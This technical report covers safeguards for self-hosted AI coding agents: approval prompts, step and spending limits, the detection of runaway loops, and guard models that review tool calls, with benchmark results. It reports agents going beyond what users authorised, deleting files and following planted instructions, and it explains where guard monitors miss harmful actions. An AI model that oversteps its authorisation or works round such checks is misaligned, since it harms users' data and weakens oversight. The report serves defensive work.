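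The survey that found no automated intent checks dates from April 2026, so its evidence from industry is now out of date. Claude Code's guard model uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to check whether the user authorised the action. It has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Companies no longer all treat a person's approval of each action as essential.

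The argument about missing information has stronger support. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version of its guard model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

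Wang and colleagues describe users as "OK-button machines." They respond to the objection that human approval can't scale by calling for prompts that are better designed than today's. They cite browser warnings as a precedent. Most people ignored the early warnings, and researchers got better results by simplifying the language, showing fewer warnings and making safe choices automatic.

The experiment and the argument for human participation are therefore compatible, because people are poor at working out what a command will do but know what they want. In Ana's accident, her intent was clear. She lacked only the real value of OUT, which software could have looked up. But only she can say whether the newsletter should go to all her customers today.

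### Asking less often and showing more

The sorting test reduces the number of prompts, but in one study it did no better than a simpler rule that asks before any change. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs from two agent benchmarks, containing 8,761 tool calls. A gate based on reversibility would have asked for confirmation of 1,904 of those calls, or roughly 1.6 per run, while the simpler rule would have asked for confirmation of 1,895. The reversibility gate saves more prompts when many changes are easy to undo, as they are for a coding agent that works in a Git repository.

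Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee better answers, so the prompts themselves have to improve. Yan let a third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group separately. In Anthropic's experiment, too, people rejected only 17% of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts.

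The most useful change is to show what an action will affect, which the prompts that Zhong and colleagues studied did not do. Ana would learn much more from "Delete `/home/ana`, 48,000 files" than from `rm -rf "$OUT"`. OpenClaw's approval cards can include similar details for messages, payments and public posts, such as the number of recipients and whether they are outside the organisation. The tool that requests approval has to supply these details, or the person sees the ordinary card.

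With LangGraph, a developer can give the agent a dedicated deletion step and calculate the effect before asking:

```python
def delete_folder(state):
    path = os.path.realpath(state["folder"])
    answer = interrupt({
        "question": "Delete this folder and everything in it?",
        "path": path,
        "files": count_files(path),
    })
    if answer["approved"] and answer["path"] == path:
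        shutil.rmtree(path)
```

The first line finds the real location, and `count_files` is a short function that the developer writes. The program that displays the question sends back Ana's decision along with the path she saw, because LangGraph runs the step again from the top after she answers. If the folder has changed in the meantime, the two paths differ and the code deletes nothing. The step checks only deletions that go through it, so the agent's shell commands still need a sandbox.

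Approving a plan at the start lets people clarify what they want while they are still thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues propose that the software look for ambiguities in the request before the agent starts work. For Ana, a useful plan would list each irreversible step separately and concretely, such as "send the spring newsletter to 4,200 customers" rather than "finish the campaign". She could then remove the newsletter step, change its audience or approve it with a limit.

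A plan can't reveal mistakes that happen later. "Clear the build folder, compile and run the tests" is a good plan even when OUT points to the wrong place. Ana's approval of a plan should therefore cover an irreversible step only if the step's details still match the plan when the agent reaches it. If the list has grown from 4,200 customers to 42,000, the harness should ask her again.

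## Setting limits on steps, time and spending

Confirmation prompts do little to stop an agent that keeps repeating a harmless action. Suppose Ana goes home on Friday evening and leaves her agent to fix a failing test. The test needs a network port that the sandbox blocks, so no change to the code will make it pass. The agent edits a file, runs the test, gets the same error and tries again. Her allow-list covers the test command and every edit stays inside the project, so no confirmation prompt appears. Unless the model stops on its own, only a limit on steps, time or spending will end the run before Monday.

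### What a limit can count

| Limit | What it counts | Where the count happens | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Requests to the model | In the agent loop | Many tool calls in one response |
| Tool calls | Individual tool calls | Just before execution | Model calls that lead to no tool call |
| Graph steps | Rounds of a workflow | In the scheduler that picks the next part to run | Loops inside one part |
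| Time | Seconds since a command or run began | In a timer, or in a check between steps | Anything that does its damage quickly |
| Retries | Attempts at one failed operation | Around that operation | An operation that succeeds and then starts again |
| Tokens | Text sent to and generated by the model | After each model call | Charges for tools |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by a price | After each model call | Anything without a listed price |
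| Repeated actions | Identical tool calls, often with identical results | In the record of recent tool calls | Loops in which some detail changes each time |

These limits help with harm that builds up through repetition, such as bills, full disks and duplicate e-mails, but almost none of them would stop a single destructive action, such as the deletion of Ana's home directory.

A deployer needs a time limit on each command as well as one on the whole run. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, a guide to running LangGraph workflows on Temporal's software, shows a node with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt and three attempts. One visit to that node can therefore take about 90 seconds, plus any waiting between attempts. If the workflow returns to the node a thousand times, it gets a new allowance each time. A limit on the whole run would stop this repetition, but if the harness checks the clock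 only between steps, it can't interrupt a command that hangs.

Detecting repeated actions might not stop Ana's loop, because the agent makes a slightly different edit before each test, so consecutive tool calls are never identical. A detector could also wrongly stop an agent that repeats the same status check while waiting for a long build. OpenClaw's optional loop detector has to tell these two cases apart.

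### The settings and their default values

LangGraph's setting is `recursion_limit` in Python and `recursionLimit` in JavaScript. It limits the number of super-steps, or rounds in which LangGraph runs every node that is ready. Current LangChain agents run on LangGraph, according to LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24*, so the same limit applies to them.

The limit counts super-steps, which are easy to mistake for individual calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. A reply by pawel-twardziak explains that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many calls the round contains. An agent that makes N model calls therefore uses about 2N super-steps, so a limit of 25 allows 12 model calls. Add-on code that runs before or after the model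 can use further super-steps. If one such step runs before each model call and another runs after it, a limit of 25 allows only six model calls.

An agent can take many more actions than the step limit suggests, because it can make several tool calls in one round. In nirgi's run, it made 60 tool calls in about 16 rounds. An agent with a limit of 25 super-steps can therefore send more than 25 e-mails. LangChain has a separate limit on individual tool calls, which is better for capping the number of e-mails.

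LangChain's JavaScript documentation gives the default as 25. The Python default is less certain. LangChain's Python documentation from August 2025 and its reference page *recursion_limit* both give 25. But Krish Naik's *When a loop will not stop*, a tutorial for LangGraph 1.2, describes the default as high enough that a sensible program never reaches it. A limit of 25 doesn't seem to fit that description, because 13 model calls would exceed it. An environment variable can also change the default, so it is safest to pass the limit explicitly with every run.

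Products built on LangGraph may set their own limits. The JavaScript version of Deep Agents, LangChain's library for agents that work on long tasks, sets the limit to 10,000, according to a forum answer in *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*. That permits roughly 5,000 model calls. LangChain's Deep Agents Code rejects any limit below 25 and uses the next configured value or the default instead. A deployer who enters 10 could therefore end up with a much higher limit.

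OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, limits the number of turns with `max_turns`. A turn is one model call and the tool calls that follow from it. The default limit in version 0.6.0 is 10, according to Tessl, which publishes a copy of the library's documentation.

| Software | Setting | Default | Approximate model calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, JavaScript | `recursionLimit` | 25 | 12 |
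| LangGraph, Python | `recursion_limit` | 25 in older documentation | 12 |
| Deep Agents, JavaScript | `recursionLimit` | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | `max_turns` | 10 | 10 |

LangChain's older AgentExecutor limits an agent's steps with `max_iterations`, and LangChain warns that disabling it may cause infinite loops. CrewAI's equivalent is `max_iter`. Developers can change both settings for each agent, so the first place to check an agent's limit is its own code, followed by the documentation for the installed version.

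A limit set in the code may also fail to take effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the same program stopped at 25 on LangChain's deployment service. Stopping early is the safer error. If the service ignored a limit below 25 in the same way, the program could run for more steps than the developer intended.

### What happens to unfinished work

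When a LangGraph run exceeds its limit, LangGraph raises an error and doesn't return the partial result to the calling program. If the developer has set up a checkpointer, the program can still read the state saved after the last completed super-step, or resume from there with a higher limit. LangChain's separate limits on model and tool calls can instead end the run normally, so the program receives what the agent has done so far.

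The Agents SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error when a run exceeds its turn limit. OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how a developer can replace the error with a prepared answer, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish within the limit. LangChain's AgentExecutor returns such a message automatically, according to the software vendor Future AGI. The message is convenient for a person reading it, but a script might process it as a finished result.

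When LangGraph abandons a run at the limit, it doesn't undo file edits or recall sent messages. Krish Naik's tutorial says that "nothing is left half applied", but that can only be true of the data LangGraph itself manages. If Ana's agent reaches the limit after renaming a database column in four of seven files, her project won't work until someone finishes the change or reverts it. A Git commit before the run makes reverting easy.

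Actions that affect the outside world need more care. Suppose the agent sends Ana's newsletter in batches of 500 and stops after the third. If Ana then restarts the task from the beginning, 1,500 customers will get the newsletter twice. To prevent this, the agent has to record each batch it sends somewhere that remains available after the run ends.

### The cost of a runaway loop

Each call in the loop sends a longer prompt than the one before. If the first call sends c tokens and each step adds d, call number k sends c + (k − 1)d. Adding up n calls gives:

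`total = nc + dn(n − 1)/2`

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With c = 10,000 and d = 2,000, the totals are:

| Steps | Tokens sent | Tokens sent with a 128,000-token window | New tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 28,000 |
| 25 | 850,000 | 850,000 | 58,000 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | At most 9.3 million | 208,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.009 billion | At most 124 million | 2.0 million |

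A 1,000-step run has 40 times as many steps as a 25-step run but uses nearly 1,200 times as many tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the cost rises from 85 cents to $1,009.

A real loop would usually cost less than that. By step 1,000 a single call would contain about two million tokens, more than many models accept, so the third column assumes that the harness shortens the conversation whenever it would exceed 128,000 tokens. Once shortening begins, the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Caching also lowers the cost. If the server keeps its work on the earlier part of the conversation, it has to process only the new tokens, as the last column shows. Providers often charge a reduced price for cached tokens, so a bill would fall somewhere between the columns.

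With a self-hosted model there is no bill per token. The costs are the time on the graphics processor (GPU), the electricity or rent, and whatever the agent's tools charge. Ana's loop runs from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, or 63 hours. If a step takes 30 seconds, the agent takes 7,560 steps. With invented but plausible prices, that comes to:

| Cost | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
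| Electricity at home | 400 watts, $0.30 per kilowatt-hour | About $7.60 |
| Rented GPU, in place of her own | $2 per hour | $126 |
| Paid web search | One search per step, 1 cent each | About $76 |

When the model runs on Ana's own machine, a paid search costs ten times as much as the electricity to run the model, and a tool that starts cloud servers could cost far more. The loop also keeps the GPU busy all weekend, so other jobs that use the model have to wait.

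### Money limits for a model without a price

Software normally uses a price list to enforce a money limit. After each call, it multiplies the number of tokens by the model's price and adds the result to a running total. A model that Ana downloaded may not be on the list. If the software treats a missing price as zero, the total stays at zero and the limit never takes effect. Stopping with an error is safer, but a deployer who responds by turning off the money limit has only call and time limits left.

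Ana can check this by setting a limit of one cent, entering a small made-up price if the software allows it, and giving the agent a harmless task with several steps. If the total is still zero afterwards, the spending limit does not protect her.

For a self-hosted model, a time limit is a simpler way to cap spending, because the cost of the machine is proportional to the hours it runs. If Ana rents a GPU for $2 an hour and wants to spend no more than $20, she can limit the run to ten hours. She also has to shut down the machine when the run ends, because she pays for it even when it is idle.

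Neither kind of limit covers paid tools unless the harness has their prices. A spending cap or prepaid balance on the account with the outside service is a better way to limit that spending. It applies whichever agent or script makes the call, and it still works if the harness has miscounted.

### Looking for loops without a limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched public code for loops in which an agent could keep calling models or tools with no effective limit. They call these infinite agentic loops. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads an agent's source code without running it:

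1. It records the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits, along with any data that grows from one round to the next.
2. It adds connections that the framework creates. For example, a LangGraph workflow can return to an earlier node although the code contains no ordinary loop.
3. It looks for cycles that the agent can reach and that repeat something costly or keep adding to the conversation.
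4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A default limit in the framework counts if it applies to that cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main test, removes candidates that look harmless.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, all applications rather than tutorials or frameworks. Steps 1 to 4 produced 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 (91.9%), across 47 projects. The other six candidates had a limit in a form IAL-Scan couldn't recognise.

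Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project, in code that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. In simplified form, it reads:

```python
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
    for tool_call in result.tool_calls:
        if tool_call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(result)
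            messages.append(tool_message(tool_call))
        else:
            break
```

No limit on calls or time applies, so the loop continues until the model returns a response that doesn't end in a tool call. Each web search adds two messages to the conversation, and the next call to the model sends the whole conversation again.

The `break` at the end exits only the inner loop, so it doesn't stop the outer one. If the model calls a different tool first, the code adds nothing to the conversation and sends the same messages again. If the model always gives the same response to the same messages, the loop would never end.

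Most of the confirmed cases are retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16), or conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). In one of the retry cases, a project called LiteRAG, the program repeatedly requests a plan from the model until it can read the answer. This seems especially risky with a small self-hosted model, which is more likely to get the format wrong repeatedly.

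The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but that figure is a minimum. IAL-Scan covers eight frameworks and only loops that are visible in the code, so it would not detect Ana's agent failing the same test all weekend. It also missed seven loops it should have found, which Hou and colleagues confirmed by checking the results of two other methods. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had candidates, and nobody searched the remaining 6,285 for missed cases. Three runs of the last step with the same language model gave 68, 64 and 60 confirmed loops.

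The 0.7% figure isn't an accident rate either, because the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, which doesn't show that any of them has ever run out of control. They do cite user reports of real loops, including one about delegation between CrewAI agents and another about a LangGraph agent that kept going until the recursion limit stopped it.

A developer checking a single project would lose little by skipping the language model in step 5 and reading the candidates directly. The 340 candidates came from 264 projects, so each project usually had only one or two. Asking a coding agent to look for the loops works less well. Codex found 50 of the 68, reported 140 suspected loops in all, and ran out of time or failed in 75 projects.

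### How a limit can miss the loop

A limit stops a loop only if it counts the step that repeats. In Bisheng, the loop is inside the code for calling a model, so a framework that counts model calls from outside may count one call while the code makes hundreds. Hou and colleagues found a similar loop in an assistant published by NVIDIA, where the code keeps prompting the model to "Respond with a real output" after an empty answer. If code like this runs as one LangGraph node, the whole loop happens within a single super-step, so the recursion limit never stops it.

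When each agent has its own turn limit, sub-agents increase the total number of model calls a run can make. For example, if an agent may take ten turns and starts one sub-agent in each, and every sub-agent may also take ten turns, together they can make 110 model calls without any agent exceeding its limit. If the main agent starts three sub-agents per turn, they can make 310.

Retries have the same effect. If the software that contacts the model tries each request up to six times, and the workflow runs a failing step up to three times, one step can send 18 requests. Slow self-hosted models make this more likely, because the software may time out and resend the request while the server is still processing the first one.

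Retries can also reset a step limit after it has stopped a run. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs*, a LangChain user asks how a main agent can catch a sub-agent's recursion error and try again without starting the same loop. Each new attempt gets the full number of steps, so the main agent needs its own limit on attempts. A script that automatically resumes from the last checkpoint with a higher limit would have the same problem.

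The outermost loop is often a schedule. If a job starts every five minutes and always fails after 25 model calls, it makes 7,200 calls a day. Under the earlier assumptions, those calls use about 245 million tokens, even though every run stays within its limit. A daily total kept outside the agent would catch this.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks share one budget across everything a run starts, including sub-agents and retries. Until a framework does that, a deployer can get much of the benefit by running the harness under a single timer that ends all its processes when it expires.

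### Choosing the numbers

pawel-twardziak suggests limits of 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, with the recursion limit at 200 as a backstop. The lower limits can end the run normally, and the recursion limit then matters only if something has gone wrong with them. Fifteen calls may be enough for an assistant that answers questions, but a coding agent often needs more.

Ana can use the log from her allow-list to choose better limits. If her longest successful task took 40 model calls, she might set the limit at 80, with ten minutes per command and two hours for the whole run. At 30 seconds per step, the 80-call limit would have ended her Friday loop after about 40 minutes.

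Users learn from LangGraph's error message that they can raise the step limit. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, UK59 quotes the message from a run that reached 25 steps. LangChain's troubleshooting page, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, recommends checking for an infinite loop if the user didn't expect many steps. It adds that complex workflows can reach the default limit without any fault, and its example for them raises the limit to 1,000. But Krish Naik says in a tutorial that raising the limit is almost never the fix.

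The last few steps in the log usually show which situation applies. If they differ and the work is progressing, resuming with a higher limit is reasonable. Ana would find the same port error after every test, so she should allow the port in the sandbox before she restarts the agent.

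## Running a guard model on one's own hardware

A step limit would have ended Ana's Friday loop, but it doesn't distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. Her allow-list covers only commands she has foreseen, and nobody answers prompts at the weekend. A guard model can assess an unfamiliar command while she is away. If she wants to keep her data on her own machine, she has to run the guard model there alongside the model that drives the agent, so the guard model has to be fairly small.

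### What goes in and what comes out

The harness sends a guard model some or all of the following: a policy defining what is forbidden, the user's request, the proposed tool call, and the earlier calls with their results. The guard model returns a verdict, often with a category, a score or a reason.

Some guard models have a fixed policy. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the deployer writes it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A policy for Ana, loosely modelled on an example in documentation from UC San Diego, might read:

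```
Return JSON only.

Block a command if it could
1. delete or overwrite files the user did not ask to change,
2. change anything outside /home/ana/shop, or
3. send, publish or buy something.

If the effect depends on a script, variable or build file
that is not shown, answer "unclear".

{"verdict": "allow" | "block" | "unclear", "reason": "..."}
```

The guard model should answer "unclear" for `. ./settings.sh; rm -rf "$OUT"`, because the value of OUT is in `settings.sh`. The harness could ask Ana, or refuse if she is away. OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy.

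When the guard model refuses an action, the harness can end the run, ask a person, or pass the refusal to the agent so that it can try something else. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared ending the run with passing the refusal to the agent, using the same guard model on tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 26.9% of the users' tasks without a guard, 20.8% when a refusal ended the run, and 42.8% when the agent received the guard's analysis and carried on. Feedback should also help when the agent makes a mistake without being attacked, since an agent that learns its command would delete source files can clear the build folder another way.

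An agent that keeps getting refusals can also waste an overnight run, or eventually find a harmful alternative that the guard model misses. To limit this, Auto-review, OpenAI's guard model for Codex, stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The same document says the user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action.

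### Models trained on text and models trained on actions

Many guard models were built for content moderation. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team, classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists its categories, which include violence, sexual content, self-harm, copyright violation and personal information, but not deleting the wrong folder. A model trained on these categories is therefore unlikely to flag a command like `rm -rf "$OUT"`.

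Mou and colleagues built TS-Guard, a model that judges tool calls. It reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call, then writes a short analysis and assesses whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and how safe the call is.

Training made a large difference on their benchmark. When users asked for something harmful, Qwen3Guard flagged 85% of the unsafe tool calls. When the request was harmless and a planted instruction caused the unsafe call, it flagged 7.6% in one set of tasks and 1.7% in another. TS-Guard flagged 97%, 94% and 89% in the same three sets. A general model can flag too many safe calls. Qwen2.5-7B, from which Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard, flagged 99% of the unsafe calls in the last set but classified only 44% of all calls correctly, compared with 92% for TS-Guard.

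Those results don't directly apply to accidents, because Mou and colleagues trained and tested TS-Guard on malicious requests and planted instructions. In Ana's case the request is harmless and there is no attacker, so the right answer to TS-Guard's first two questions is no. Only the third question could catch the mistake, and the training data contained no honest mistakes.

LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit from Meta, has a similar focus. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes a small classifier for planted instructions (PromptGuard 2), a checker for insecure code (CodeShield), and AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. AlignmentCheck is the part most relevant to accidents, although Meta's *AlignmentCheck* presents it as a defence against hijacking, and *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls it experimental.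 It might detect an agent that starts reorganising Ana's photographs unasked, but probably not the faulty deletion, which looks exactly like what she asked for.

AlignmentCheck also doesn't run locally as supplied. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* tells users to enter a key for Together, a company that hosts models. A developer can replace the hosted model, as Mou and colleagues did when they ran the check with TS-Guard, but that takes some programming.

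### Memory and delay

| Guard | Trained to judge | Parameters | Memory | Typical delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Text, against any written policy | 21 billion, 3.6 billion active at a time | 12 to 16 GB | 0.6 s on a hosted service |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Harmful text | 8 billion | About 16 GB | 0.3 s |
| TS-Guard | Tool calls | 7 billion | About 14 GB | 1.4 to 3.9 s |
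| LlamaFirewall | Planted instructions, insecure code, departures from the user's goal | 22 or 86 million for PromptGuard 2 | Under 0.2 GB for PromptGuard 2 | No comparable figure |

LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists a minimum of 12 GB of system memory, while Featherless's page of the same name says the model should fit on a graphics card with 16 GB. Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says the larger version, with 117 billion parameters, needs a data-centre GPU. The PromptGuard sizes come from Meta. The other memory figures are estimates based on two bytes per parameter. Compressing a model to four bits per parameter would cut these estimates to about a quarter, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. The text the model reads takes up additional memory.

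The delays are medians from Wu and colleagues, except for the lower TS-Guard figure, which Mou and colleagues measured. TS-Guard is slower than Qwen3Guard partly because it writes an analysis averaging about 200 tokens before its verdict. At eight checks per task, TS-Guard would add about half a minute on Wu and colleagues' hardware and possibly more on a home machine.

For many self-hosters, memory will be the bigger obstacle. If Ana's graphics card has 24 GB and the agent's model uses 18 GB, none of the three larger guards will fit in the remaining 6 GB without compression. She could use the agent's own model as the guard, with a different prompt. This avoids loading a second model, but the model may repeat its own mistake, as with OpenHands' risk ratings.

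A busy GPU can also delay the guard's response until the harness times out. Codex reports these timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The deployer should check that the harness doesn't run the command when the guard fails to respond.

### Whether any harness turns one on

OpenClaw, OpenHands and Codex run a guard model on the deployer's hardware only if the deployer sets it up. OpenClaw's reviewer is opt-in. In OpenHands, the agent's own model usually rates risk, rather than a separate guard. OpenHands also supports a checker from the company GraySwan, which receives the conversation history and pending actions on its own servers. A self-hoster who uses it gives up much of the privacy of a local model.

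Codex comes closest to being an open-source framework with a guard model on by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) introduced Auto-review in April 2026 as an alternative to asking the user for approval. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), Auto-review is the default reviewer only when it is available and the user selects OpenAI's cybersecurity model, which doesn't help someone who runs Codex with their own model. Claude Code has made its guard model a default, but it is proprietary.

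### A test with safe twins

Wu and colleagues have published the most useful comparison for self-hosters. They ran the same agent, based on the model GLM-5.3-Flash, with different systems approving its shell commands. The agent's only tool was the shell, and it could take at most 60 steps per task.

SABER, the first of the two benchmarks, contains 682 tasks in which a developer makes a legitimate request and the obvious way of fulfilling it does harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. In 275 tasks, someone has planted instructions in the project. In another 174, the agent can easily make a mistake while carrying out a reasonable request. In the remaining 233, the user explicitly asks for something that is dangerous given the state of the project.

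Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects in the YoloFS study. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to deploy a website, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. Each task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, but in the twin the tool does only what the user asked for. Blocking the tool in a twin is therefore always a false block, so a system can't do well on both sets of tasks by refusing everything.

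| Approval system | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: harmful command blocked | YoloFS-Ext: safe twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – | – |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
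| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (no approver, the agent can undo) | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The three guard models barely reduced harm on SABER. Wu and colleagues ran each task once, and the 95% interval for the agent's harm rate without approval, 16.6% to 23.1%, overlaps the intervals for all three. Single runs can vary by several points. On YoloFS-Ext, Qwen3Guard blocked nothing, yet harm was four percentage points lower than with no approval, a difference that must be mostly chance. The gaps of about one point for TS-Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on SABER are therefore no evidence of a benefit.

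On YoloFS-Ext, the guard models blocked the harmful command about as often as its harmless version, because their input didn't include the tool's code. Results were worse with TS-Guard than with no guard. It blocked 39% of all commands but seldom the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tool before running it.

CARE, which decides most cases with fixed rules, did at least as well on SABER as any of the guard models. Someone with little memory to spare on their own hardware would be better off with careful rules than with one of these models.

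The choice of agent model made a larger difference than any guard model. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, caused harm in 52.7% of SABER tasks when it ran without approval, more than twice the rate of GLM-5.3-Flash. If a machine has enough memory for only one improvement, a better agent model would probably help more than a guard model.

SABER mixes attacks with accidents, and Wu and colleagues break the results down by type of harm but not by scenario. The two types closest to this report's concern are the destruction of files and the destruction of data. The published percentages imply 124 tasks of these types. Harm occurred in 28 of them with no approval, 27 with TS-Guard, 26 with gpt-oss-safeguard, 22 with Qwen3Guard, 18 with CARE and 16 with Caper. Caper's lead over CARE is only two tasks here, but it is much larger for leaked information and tampered code.

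Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Caper is their own system, so the correction deserves some suspicion. But Caper also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with 22.9% without approval.

### Running the command before judging it

Caper does better on YoloFS-Ext because its approver sees what a command did. The agent works inside a Docker container, and Caper handles each shell command in five steps:

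1. It takes a snapshot of the container, which takes about a third of a second.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off, records the command's system calls, and holds back the output. Limits on time, memory and processes apply.
3. It condenses the recording into a report of effects. The report lists files that the command created, changed or deleted, connections it tried to make, output it produced, and reads of files that hold passwords. For small text files it includes the changed lines. The report has a median size of 0.9 KB, against 62.5 KB for the raw recording.
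4. It sends the report to a language model, the approver, along with the user's task, the conversation and the command. The approver answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way instead of repeating the operation in another form.

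An allowed command runs only once, because the trial run becomes the real one. Caper adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, not counting the approver's 3.2 seconds.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which would also have dropped three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. The report needs to include changed lines mainly to catch overwritten files. Without those lines, an overwritten file looks much like any other edited file, so the number of tasks with harm from overwriting rose from 3 to 10.

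If Ana's agent deleted `/workspace` instead of `/workspace/build`, the report would list her source files among the deletions. But Caper can restore only the container's own files, and Docker's ordinary snapshots leave out folders mounted from the host, like hers. To make her files restorable, she would probably have to copy the project into the container and fetch the results afterwards.

Like YoloFS, Caper can't take back anything that has left the machine, so it doesn't help with Ana's newsletter or the order database. With the network off, the command fails and the approver sees only an attempted connection. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to places such as package registries, whose downloads stay in the container, or routing traffic to a proxy that records each request and sends back a placeholder. Neither option sends the real newsletter, so Ana still has to confirm that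 step herself. Caper also leaves file edits to the harness.

### A hosted approver in a local design

Caper's approver was GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Everything else in Caper can run on the deployer's machine, so a fully local version needs only a different approver. Wu and colleagues tried a weaker approver on YoloFS-Ext but don't name it, so it's unclear whether it would run on a home computer.

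| Approver | What it saw | Harm | Safe twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same, plus effects predicted from the files | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Only the command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Weaker model | Conversation and command | 25.5% | 53.9% |
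| Weaker model | The same, plus observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

When the weaker model saw the effects of commands, it became much less likely to block harmless ones, but it didn't prevent more harm. The share of tasks in which harm occurred rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, a difference of eight tasks that could be chance. That was still less than half of the 71.6% without approval. A local version would therefore probably be worth having, but a deployer can't count on getting Caper's headline figures.

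Giving a local model less to read might help. GPT-5.6 Luna did best when it saw only the command and its effects, and a small model is more likely than a large one to lose track in a long conversation. But nobody has tested this with a small model, and the task in YoloFS-Ext is unusually easy because all the damage falls on files the user never mentioned. In ordinary work the approver also needs to see the user's request, because whether it is right to delete a folder depends on what the user asked for.

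A compromise is to host the agent's model locally and use a provider only for the reviews. At Wu and colleagues' prices, this costs about 1.4 cents per task. The provider would receive commands, lists of files and fragments of changed text. Caper hides the contents of files it recognises as sensitive, but it might miss Ana's customer list.

### How many refusals would be mistakes

A false-block rate of 1.0% sounds negligible, but harmless commands greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent runs 10,000 commands. Ten are then dangerous and 9,990 are safe. With the rates from YoloFS-Ext:

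| System | Dangerous commands blocked, of 10 | Safe commands blocked, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Caper | 8.4 | 100 |
| CARE | 0.2 | 200 |
| TS-Guard | 0.9 | 879 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 1,568 |

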